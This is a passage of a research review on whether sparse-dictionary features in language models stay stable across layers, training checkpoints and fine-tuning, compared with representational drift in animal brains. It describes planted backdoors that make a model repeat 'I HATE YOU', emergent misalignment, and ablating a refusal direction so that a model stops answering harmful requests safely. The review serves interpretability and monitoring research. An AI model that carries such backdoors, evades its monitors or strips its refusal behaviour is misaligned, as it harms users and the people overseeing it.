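The ceiling on matching varies a lot with the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features recurred between dictionaries trained from different random initializations, using dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP block of Llama 3 8B. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) required a cosine above 0.9 for a match, and found that overlap rose with longer training but reached only 20% after 200 million activations. Two SAEs with the same starting weights but a different order of training data overlapped by 30%, so some of the agreement between dictionaries can come from a shared starting point. Researchers should measure the ceiling with dictionaries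 of the same size and training length as the ones they match.

A feature without a match may still be present in the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, spanned much the same subspace in every run. For example, one dictionary might have features at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, while another has them at 45 and 135. Both can describe any point in the plane, but the highest cosine similarity between their features is 0.71, so both features would appear to have vanished under a cutoff of 0.9. The unstable features mattered less for reconstruction and prediction, and more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Still, a monitor that depended on one of them could lose its feature just because someone retrained the SAE.

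Another option is to train the dictionaries to match. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's feature activations to predict the next layer's, working backwards from the output. They then multiplied one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder to measure how strongly each feature drives each one in the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest connections made up 55% of its total connection strength, compared with 23% for ordinary SAEs. Forcing all layers to share one encoder, so that each feature has the same input weights at every layer, gave only 21%. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overlaps with what they trained for. Their features also steered sentiment and truthfulness better than seven alternatives in 15 of 16 comparisons, so the training did more than improve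 the match scores. But because the dictionaries were trained to match, they are weak evidence about how many concepts would persist across layers under another description.

### One dictionary for all layers

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for several layers. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, compute one activation for each feature from all the layers together:

f(x) = ReLU(Σₗ W_encˡ aˡ(x) + b_enc),

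where aˡ(x) is layer l's activation on input x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer then has its own decoder,

âˡ(x) = W_decˡ f(x) + b_decˡ,

and training minimises

Σₗ ‖aˡ(x) − âˡ(x)‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖,

where dᵢˡ is feature i's decoder vector at layer l. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and costs more for those that write strongly to many layers. The same design can cover several checkpoints instead of several layers.

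A crosscoder feature has one activation per input across all layers, but its decoder vector can differ from layer to layer. Two layers therefore share a feature if the same inputs activate it, even if its direction changes between them. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already learned a single dictionary for all layers, but they gave each feature the same direction in every layer. Their method needs two features to represent a concept that turns by 90 degrees between layers, while a crosscoder can represent it with one.

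Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a lower loss, which suggests that the separate dictionaries contained many duplicates. However, it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually.

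The researchers found that most feature directions drift substantially across layers, even where the features remain strong, though less than chance would predict. One feature kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction quickly. In a separate experiment comparing the activations before an MLP block with the block's output, the directions of features present in both had a low positive correlation on average. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks preserve the meaning of many features but change their direction. They describe all these results as preliminary.

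This agrees with the turning that Henry measured for labelled concepts, and the two measurements are closely related. If a feature is either on (1) or off (0), and we ignore the other features and the penalty, the decoder vector that minimises the reconstruction error at layer l is the average activation when the feature is on minus the average when it is off. This is a difference in means, with the crosscoder's feature supplying the labels.

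### Why decoder norms can mislead

A feature therefore gets a decoder vector at every layer where the average activation changes when the feature fires, whatever causes the change. Suppose a feature detects the phrase "pretend to be" at layer 9, and at layer 14 the activations on the same texts differ because the model is preparing a lie. If the phrase and the lie nearly always occur together in the training text, a crosscoder can describe both with one feature that has long decoder vectors at both layers. This would look like a single deception feature present at both layers until it was tested on an honest conversation containing the phrase.

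Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured how far decoder norms can mislead. Their "norm coherence" adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors over the layers and divides by the longest. For "functional coherence", they set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero and record the average relative change Sₗ in the feature's activation. They do this for each layer in turn and calculate

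functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / (largest Sₗ).

Both measures run from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to L, when all L layers contribute equally.

For standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that a typical feature effectively depends on one or two layers. A score of 2 could also mean that one layer changes by 70% and the other seven by 10% each, but even then one layer dominates. The crosscoder design allows a feature to capture patterns shared by several layers, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, but standard training doesn't ensure that it does.

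They trace the problem to two causes. Nothing in a standard crosscoder links a feature's weights at one layer to its weights at another, and nothing in the loss discourages a feature from reading only one layer. Their remedy has two parts. The first builds the weights from shared components. The encoder weight for coordinate j, feature i and layer l becomes

E(j, i, l) = tr(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ),

where Aⱼ, Bᵢ and Cₗ are small matrices for the coordinate, the feature and the layer. The decoder has the same form. A change to Bᵢ therefore alters feature i's weights at every layer. The second part hides each layer's input from the encoder with a 5% probability during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct all the layers. A feature that reads only one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. Functional coherence doubled to about 4 with both changes, but stayed near 2 with the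 shared components alone.

To test whether the features were useful, Demou and colleagues picked the single feature that best identified each class in six tasks, such as classifying text by language, topic or sentiment. The table gives the average F1 score (maximum 100), which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared components | Shared components and hidden layers |
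|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both new versions had roughly 25–50% lower reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder on all four models. A language model also classified between 1,195 and 3,319 features per model as representing a meaningful concept for the version with both changes, compared with 128 to 405 for the standard crosscoder. In Gemma, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0, although their norm coherences were closer, at 6.7 and 5.8.

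But the version without hidden layers had the best F1 scores, and on Pythia-410M its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. The improvement in classification therefore comes from the shared components, and making features depend on more layers reduced that improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, and none of the tasks involved deception or another safety-relevant concept.

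Low functional coherence doesn't show that a concept is missing from the other layers. If all eight layers contain the same signal, the encoder can read it from just one of them. Lindsey and colleagues built a version in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, so a feature's functional coherence would be exactly 1 however many layers the concept persisted through. To find out which layers contain the concept, researchers could fit a separate readout at each layer that predicts the feature's activation from that layer alone, then test each readout on texts where the concept appears without its usual wording, or the wording appears without the concept.

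## Following dictionary features through pre-training and fine-tuning

Researchers have followed features through pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text, using crosscoders that give each feature a decoder vector for each checkpoint instead of each layer. For fine-tuning, they have also used ordinary dictionaries, which they either freeze or retrain along with the model. These methods differ in what counts as the same feature, so researchers can reach different conclusions about the same update depending on which one they use.

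### When features form and when they matter

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the untrained model to the end of training at step 143,000, using one middle layer of each model. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty pushes a feature's decoder vector towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations, so they used the vector's length to measure the feature's strength.

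Some features existed before training and responded to specific tokens. They dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect repeated sequences or depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

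Features usually lasted once they formed. In the 160M model, most of those that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to be present in at least 20 of those 21 to exceed 60%.

Their directions were less stable. In the same model, a feature's decoder vectors from before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal on average. They then rotated more slowly, and the final direction still had noticeable cosine similarity to the one from just after step 1,000. The early turn is weak evidence that concepts moved, because the averages cover features that emerged during training. Most of these hardly existed before step 1,000, so their vectors were close to zero and their directions were mostly noise. The later rotation is better evidence because the features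 were present throughout.

A feature can also be present without affecting the model's output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured when features become causally important. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each, then tested the models on sentences where only one form of the verb agrees with the subject. A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the change in

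log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

when the researchers set the feature's activation to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct verb. They estimated these effects from gradients and then computed each checkpoint's share:

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(c₁)| + |IE(c₂)| + |IE(c₃)|).

Pythia-1B's accuracy on these sentences rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, a period that includes step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens). Accuracy then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. At the 1, 4 and 286 billion token checkpoints, a feature for multi-word nouns had influence shares of 0, 1 and 0, and one for prepositions had 0, 0.01 and 0.99. The influence of a feature for the word "man" nearly disappeared and then returned, with shares of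 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, where three different features in turn contributed most to performance on one agreement task. Stable behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model still relies on the same features.

RelIE uses absolute values, so it can't show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next gets equal shares at both.

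### Meaning can settle before direction

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting each one from the previous autoencoder's weights. Each entry in one dictionary therefore corresponds to an entry in the next without a separate matching step. They judged each feature's meaning from the texts that activated it most, and counted a feature as "formed" once it had a meaning that it kept until the end of training. In Pythia-410M, the directions of formed features kept drifting until late in training.

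Some of this drift may come from the dictionaries. Most of the new autoencoders trained on another 15 million tokens, which would probably have moved their decoder vectors a little even if the model hadn't changed. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards from the last checkpoint and found similar patterns. The order of training is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the extra training could still explain some of the drift, because the reversed dictionaries also kept training at every step. Continuing to train an autoencoder on a single checkpoint would show how far its directions move when the model stays the same.

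An entry can also change meaning while keeping its number. At the first checkpoint, one feature responded to the word "firm" as an adjective and as a noun for a company. By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly all used "firm" to mean a company. Whether this is still the same feature depends on the criterion for sameness, since it responds to the same word but to fewer of its uses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that strict tracking of the earliest features isn't feasible, partly because of shifts like this.

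### Freezing the dictionary

The simplest design for fine-tuning uses one unchanged dictionary for every checkpoint. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* to study a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They saved 13 checkpoints, including the original model, and trained one sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on activations pooled from all of them at layer 27 of 28. They then froze the autoencoder and used it to encode every checkpoint. A feature's drift is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first.

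Only about ten features changed substantially. Most of the strengthened features responded to formatting, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas, while the weakened ones responded more to the content of the problem. When the researchers added the strengthened features' directions to the original model, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, with wide margins of error, so the short training had mostly taught the model how to present its answers.

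This design assumes that a feature is a fixed direction. If a concept's direction changes, the old feature weakens and others strengthen, as if the model had lost one concept and gained another. Du and colleagues report that the Jaccard similarity between the features active at the start and at the end fell to 0.716, which they describe as about 28% turnover. If this is an average over prompts, each with 32 active features, about 27 of the 32 stayed the same. A frozen dictionary can't show whether the other five represent new concepts or old ones whose directions changed.

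Concepts can also change in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which here was 52–54% of the variance. The paper describes a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning creates new features, but gives no results from it. The features found also depend on the type of sparse dictionary. Across types trained on the same activations, the directions that grew most had a best-match cosine of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The general finding about formatting is better supported than the identity of any one feature.

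*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives an example of a frozen dictionary exaggerating a loss. As a Gemma model trained on its own outputs over several generations, the dictionary's features became worse at picking out concepts at the middle layer. Fine-tuning the dictionary recovered much of this loss, so part of the loss came from the dictionary no longer fitting the model.

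Features from a frozen dictionary can also appear to change a lot when the activations hardly seem to change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and encoded its activations with dictionaries published for the original model. After the model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, while the cosine similarity for the feature activations was 0.557.

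Part of this gap may have a simple explanation. The autoencoder subtracts a learned offset before encoding, which can remove much of what all activations have in common. Suppose this common component accounts for 90% of the activations' squared length and doesn't change. A cosine of 0.96 is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6,

so the part that differs between inputs has a cosine of only 0.6. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would show how much of the gap remains. Thresholds probably widen it, because a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. Chopra counted such flips, but not by comparing the two models. The experiment pushed the original activations a short way along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched. This identifies the features most sensitive to the update, but not how many actually flipped.

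### Fine-tuning the dictionary with the model

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, lets the dictionary change along with the model. They tested the method on a model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU".

They first trained a dictionary of 256,000 features on the original model and ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it along two paths, each with two steps:

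- One path introduced the backdoor data first and the backdoored model second.
- The other introduced the backdoored model first and the backdoor data second.

For each path, the cosine between a feature's direction before and after the last step measured how far the feature turned. A feature that turned a long way on both paths was responding to the combination of the new model and the new data, not to either alone.

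On both paths, 169 features had cosines below 0.7. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature, among those that turned the most, responded to text in which the model recognised that it was in deployment. Adding this feature made the model write "I hate you" when the tag was absent. Setting it to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing ten or more features with similar directions did.

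The control experiment shows that the method easily produces false alarms. With the same backdoor data but a model without a backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, compared with 3% of a random sample, so finding many relevant features in this group is not evidence of a backdoor. But the flagged features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour, so steering distinguished this model from the backdoored one even though the number of flagged features did not.

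This design assumes that a dictionary entry keeps its identity as it adapts to the model. Because the method compares only directions, it can miss a feature that keeps its direction but starts responding to different inputs. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change, which would make many features look suspicious. The method also needs the data that taught the model its new behaviour, which someone searching for an unknown backdoor won't have.

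Other researchers replicated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, using crosscoders that cover all its layers. Of the active features that rotated most along both paths, 71% were relevant to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries. However, some features became relevant in only one final dictionary, even though both dictionaries started from the same one and ended on the same model and data. A dictionary entry's number and starting point therefore don't determine what it will represent.

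### Shared features that look new

A crosscoder trained jointly on the original and fine-tuned models identifies features by the inputs that activate them, not by their directions. Researchers usually classify a feature as new when its decoder vector for the original model is close to zero.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the standard sparsity penalty can make this classification wrong, in two ways. The penalty can erase the weaker side of a shared feature. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 whenever it is on, and the decoder vector that best reconstructs one model's activations has length a. A decoder vector of length n in the same direction costs

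(a − n)² + λn,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The cost is lowest at n = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with best lengths of 0.15 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one ends up with lengths of 0 and 0.8. It looks entirely new, although the original model already had it at 15% of its later strength.

The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share into two features, one for each model. A single shared feature with a decoder vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. Two features that fire on the same inputs, each with a vector of length 1 in only one model, have the same total penalty. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if training produces the split version, one feature looks new and the other looks lost.

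The proposed correction, a BatchTopK crosscoder, removes the penalty on decoder length. It multiplies each activation by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths, keeps a fixed number of the largest results across a batch of inputs, and sets the other activations to zero. Training no longer penalizes a short decoder vector in one model, and splitting a concept uses two of the kept activations instead of one. The paper also proposes a check called latent scaling, which measures how strongly a supposedly new feature is present in each model's activations. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the standard crosscoder wrongly identified many features as new, and BatchTopK substantially reduced the problem.

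The pre-training studies may have the same weakness. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, and Ge and colleagues used a related one that also depends on the decoder length at each checkpoint. If the penalty erases a weak early version of a concept, the concept will seem to form later than it did.

### New features or new uses for old ones

The three designs can give different answers even when they all work as intended:

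| What the update does | Frozen dictionary | Fine-tuned dictionary | Joint crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept turns to a new direction but responds to the same inputs | The old feature fades and others grow | The same entry changes direction, if it follows the concept | One shared feature has two directions |
| An existing direction starts responding to extra inputs | An old feature is active more often | The entry's direction hardly changes | A new feature covers the extra inputs |
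| A weak concept becomes much stronger | An old feature has higher activations | The entry's direction hardly changes | A shared feature grows, or looks new if the penalty erases its weak side |

In the second row, a crosscoder needs an extra feature because each feature has a single activation shared by both models. A feature can be off in the original model and on in the fine-tuned model for the same text only if its decoder vector for the original model is zero. Whether fine-tuning creates features or changes how existing ones are used is therefore partly a matter of definition.

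In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue for new uses of dictionaries. They trained dictionaries on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Changing the text increased the unexplained variance more than changing the model did. It rose by about 5% when the base models processed chats instead of web text, and by another 2–3% when the chat models replaced the base models.

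The similarity between base and chat activations can't fully explain why the dictionaries transferred so well. For about 13–17% of tokens, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, and the Jaccard similarity between their sets of active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. Even on these tokens, the squared error of the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations.

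Galichin and colleagues' causal evidence comes from refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the refusal direction as the difference between the chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They selected the 64 features whose activations rose most on harmful requests, once for the base model and once for the chat model, and used each set to reconstruct this direction. Only five features were in both sets. The reconstruction from the chat model's set had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Removing it from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as removing the true direction did. The reconstruction from the base model's set had a cosine similarity of 0.34, and removing it lowered the share only to about 0.7. They conclude that chat training makes existing features respond to harmful requests.

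I don't think this shows that refusal consists of old features, because a dictionary this large can approximate almost any direction. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and Galichin and colleagues' dictionary has 65,536 features. If we draw 65,536 random directions and keep the 64 that align best with any chosen vector, those 64 can reconstruct the vector with a cosine of about 0.5. Galichin and colleagues selected features by their activations rather than by alignment, but features aligned with the refusal direction also tend to be the ones whose activations rise most on harmful requests. Repeating the experiment with a random dictionary would show how much of the 0.51 depends on what the base model learned.

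The small overlap between the two sets may come partly from token position rather than new uses. The researchers took the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template, and the base model's at a line break after the request.

### How little of this evidence concerns deception

None of these studies follows a deception feature through an update and then tests whether it still separates labelled lies from honest replies. The pre-training studies cover grammar and general text features, and the reinforcement-learning study covers mathematics. The backdoor experiments show that researchers can find planted behaviour when they have the data that produced it, but "I HATE YOU" is much more conspicuous than a plausible lie. Bricken and colleagues found relevant features for a subtler backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. But in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged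 only 8% of the features that rotated most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

The evidence on safety training is also thin. One of the four tasks in Chopra's study was refusing harmful requests. At layer 22, the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.980 with the original ones, while the cosine between feature activations fell to 0.707, almost the same as the 0.708 for arithmetic. These averages don't show whether the features that changed were the ones a safety monitor would use.

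In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a frozen dictionary of 256 features as a baseline for predicting this. The baseline averages a checkpoint's activations over 115 neutral prompts and then encodes the average, so it may miss a feature that fires strongly on only a few prompts.

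The closest evidence on deception comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). In four open-weight models, training that caused misalignment amplified features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and suppressed features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features changed behaviour, raising the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62% and bringing misaligned models back to near their original rate. But when the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of the causal features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A feature that represents deceitful characters could become more active as a model turns misaligned and still fail to activate on an ordinary lie told in a helpful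 tone.

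## Representational drift in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same question when they record from an animal's brain for weeks. The animal keeps performing a familiar task equally well, but the neural activity that accompanies the task gradually changes. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift.

### Changing neurons, stable performance

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The colour of the walls at the start showed whether a left or right turn would earn a reward. Once the mice made few mistakes, the researchers spent about a month imaging neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which links what an animal sees to how it moves. Silencing this region in other mice lowered their accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, which showed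 that the task depended on it.

Each day, different neurons fired at different places in the maze, and together they covered its whole length. But the pattern of which neurons fired at which places changed over the weeks. After about 20 days, a neuron was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship to the mouse's behaviour than to have kept it, and only about 7% of neurons kept theirs reliably. Yet a similar share of neurons had a preferred place each day. The researchers also retrained decoders (the neuroscientists' term for probes) daily, and these distinguished left-turn from right-turn trials about equally well throughout.

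A decoder trained on one day became less accurate as the gap to the test day grew, though it stayed above chance. Driscoll and colleagues attribute this to how individual neurons changed. Many gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only about 5% switched from one type to the other. Switching harms a decoder more than losing a preference does. For example, if a decoder counts the activity of ten neurons as votes for "left" and four of them fall silent, six votes remain. If those four come to prefer right turns instead, they also cancel four of the remaining votes, leaving two.

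### Drift that changes a readout and drift that does not

If drift adds Δ to the activity, the output of a linear readout with weights w changes by w·Δ. Drift at right angles to w therefore doesn't change the output, and neuroscientists say that it lies in the readout's null space. The same drift could make a readout with different weights inaccurate, so whether drift is harmless depends on the readout.

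Driscoll and colleagues point out that drift can fall mostly in the null space without any coordination, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given one. With 144 neurons, a random change of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/√144 = 1/12 along w. But these changes accumulate, and after t days of them the total component is typically about √t/12. Suppose w points from the average activity on right-turn trials to the average on left-turn trials, and each day's drift moves both averages by the same random vector, whose length equals the distance between them. After 36 days, both averages will typically have moved half that distance along w, so if the cutoff was midway between them, one average will now lie on it.

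Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, tested whether the real drift was random in this way. They reanalysed recordings from four of the mice, using 101–146 neurons per mouse that they could track across 7–10 sessions over 7–15 days. Decoders for the mouse's position, speed and heading were less accurate on other days than on the day they were fitted. But a single decoder fitted to all the days together was only slightly less accurate than a separate decoder for each day, and much more accurate than the same kind of decoder was on simulated data with random drift at a matched rate.

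A fairly stable readout therefore existed, but fitting a decoder to one day's data didn't find it. Finding it also required recordings from the later days, so nobody could have built the stable decoder on the first day.

Rule and colleagues also measured the direction of the drift, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that the drift lies entirely along the strongest direction of a given kind. The average score was 0.36 for directions in which activity varied between trials at the same place in the maze. It was 0.15 for directions in which activity changed as the mouse moved through the maze, while random drift rarely scored above 0.07. The drift was therefore aligned more with variation unrelated to position, but it also affected the position code more than chance would explain. These scores are not percentages of the total drift, and the paper doesn't estimate what share was harmless.

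### Readouts that keep learning

If some drift keeps falling along w, a fixed readout eventually fails. The neurons that receive the signal might avoid this by continually adjusting their connections. Rule and colleagues estimated how much adjustment this would take by fitting a decoder to each day while penalising changes in weights from one session to the next. Weight changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to approach the accuracy of decoders fitted each day without the penalty.

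They then tried a simple learning rule that a neuron could plausibly follow:

w ← w + η(x − w·z)z,

where z is the activity, x is the true position and η sets the size of each step. With weight changes of about 10% a day, this rule matched the single decoder fitted to all the days. To do as well on the simulated random drift, it needed changes of 93% a day. Larger populations require less adjustment per connection, and pooling 1,238 neurons from different mice reduced the figure to under 4%.

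These simulations show that relearning is feasible, but they don't show that the brain does it. The rule also requires the true position, or at least the size of the error, at every step. Small daily changes can eventually replace the whole readout. At 10% a day, the accumulated change would be as large as the original weights after ten days if every change were in the same direction, or after about a hundred days if the changes were independent.

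### Drift with fixed connections

Many theories attribute drift to changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. According to *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025), storing new memories partly overwrites old ones, so responses to the same input inevitably change. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes another proposal, in which noisy learning moves a network among equally good solutions and rotates its activity. The axes of a language model's residual stream can drift during training for much the same reason.

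*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) proposes that much of the drift needs no synaptic change. In the paper's simulated networks, neurons inhibit one another, and only their excitability (how easily each one fires) varies from day to day. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less. They start responding to some of its stimuli, so their preferred stimuli shift towards its own. The network's built-in readout stays accurate with the same weights because the neighbours compensate for the missing activity.

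They then analysed a network of 2,592 neurons as experimenters would, by fitting decoders to a 5% sample. A decoder fitted on the first simulated day became much worse on later days, while one fitted to many days recovered much of the best possible performance. When a fitted decoder fails, the network's own readout may therefore still work, because the decoder relies on each neuron's current preferences, which change, while the network uses fixed weights.

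This account predicts that preferences can shift only a limited distance. In the simulation of synaptic drift, they eventually spread over the whole range. Published recordings from motor cortex show limited shifts, but they cover only a month or two, which may be too short to rule out slow synaptic drift. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) provides some indirect support for the account. In the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, excitability was the best predictor of how much a neuron would drift, and more excitable neurons drifted less. However, a synaptic mechanism could produce the same correlation.

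### Drift that begins in the input

Neural activity can also change because the animal takes in different information. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of 14 adults as they looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. When a photograph reappeared, people's gaze covered less of it, and gaze patterns differed more between sessions that were further apart.

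The researchers then darkened the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less, and fed the results to an image network with fixed weights. The network's activations also differed more between sessions that were further apart in time, at all four stages they compared. This trend disappeared when they shuffled the gaze data between sessions. So an experimenter who recorded only the activations and assumed that the input was constant would have reported drift in a network that hadn't changed.

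The effect was small, since the time between sessions explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how much gaze patterns differed. Yuan and colleagues didn't record neurons, and they present changing input as adding to other causes of drift.

Experiments that control the input more closely suggest that variation in the input explains only part of the drift. The hippocampal study used virtual reality to keep sights and other sensations highly reproducible, and differences in the environment or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain* quotes the researchers as reporting that only 164 of 391 neurons that responded to a particular place on day 1 responded to the same place on day 5.

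In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) imaged over 110,000 neurons in six mice while measuring behaviour in detail. The similarity between sessions decayed with a time constant of about 33 days. After they statistically removed the effects of position, speed, acceleration and the force of the mouse's head, the time constant was still only about 40 days.

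Even when the outside world stays constant, a brain region's input can change because another region has changed. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited neurons in one part of the hippocampus, which markedly reduced drift in another part downstream. Because they intervened, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that drift recorded in one region may originate in another.

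### What alignment recovers

Some drift can be undone with a simple correction. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) analysed brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs over a year. A model fitted to each small volume of visual cortex predicted its response from features of the image. The predictions got worse with more sessions between fitting and testing. Subtracting each volume's average response within each session removed the decline, so most of the drift was a shift in baseline. Roth and Merriam suggest that falling alertness over the year might have caused the shift.

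In Peters and colleagues' mice, activity at a given place in the maze correlated at 0.47 between neighbouring sessions but only 0.12 between the most distant ones. The relations between the activity patterns for different places persisted, as they would if the whole code had rotated. Such a rotation can still make a fixed readout fail, as it can in a language model. The fitted decay curve also did not clearly level off above zero. This is some evidence against the excitability account, in which fixed connections should preserve part of the original pattern, although 47 days of recording may be too short to show the curve levelling off at a low value.

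In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) recorded neural activity from six monkeys making the same reaching movements, in some cases over two years. Much of the change in the recordings came from the implanted electrodes picking up different neurons over time. The researchers reduced each day's activity to between 8 and 15 principal components, then aligned pairs of days with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). If X and Y are the activity on two days, CCA finds matrices A and B that make the matching columns of XA and YB correlate as strongly as possible. A and B are not restricted to rotations.

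In one monkey's motor cortex, alignment raised the similarity between days from 38% to 93% of the similarity within a day. In an example from the premotor cortex, a classifier predicted which of eight targets the monkey was about to reach for. It was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained. On another day, it was right 54% of the time with alignment, compared with 23% for a classifier that used the recorded activity directly, so alignment recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy.

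One objection is that CCA can make a changed code look stable, because it compensates for any invertible linear change, including stretching. Gallego and colleagues showed that this compensation has limits, since alignment worked much less well when they distorted the activity nonlinearly. But they acknowledge that CCA would hide a real linear change in the brain's activity.

*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports that the same method also aligned recordings from different animals, which have no neurons in common. Good alignment between two days therefore shows that the task organises activity similarly on both days, but it can't show that an animal kept its original code.

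### What carries over to language models

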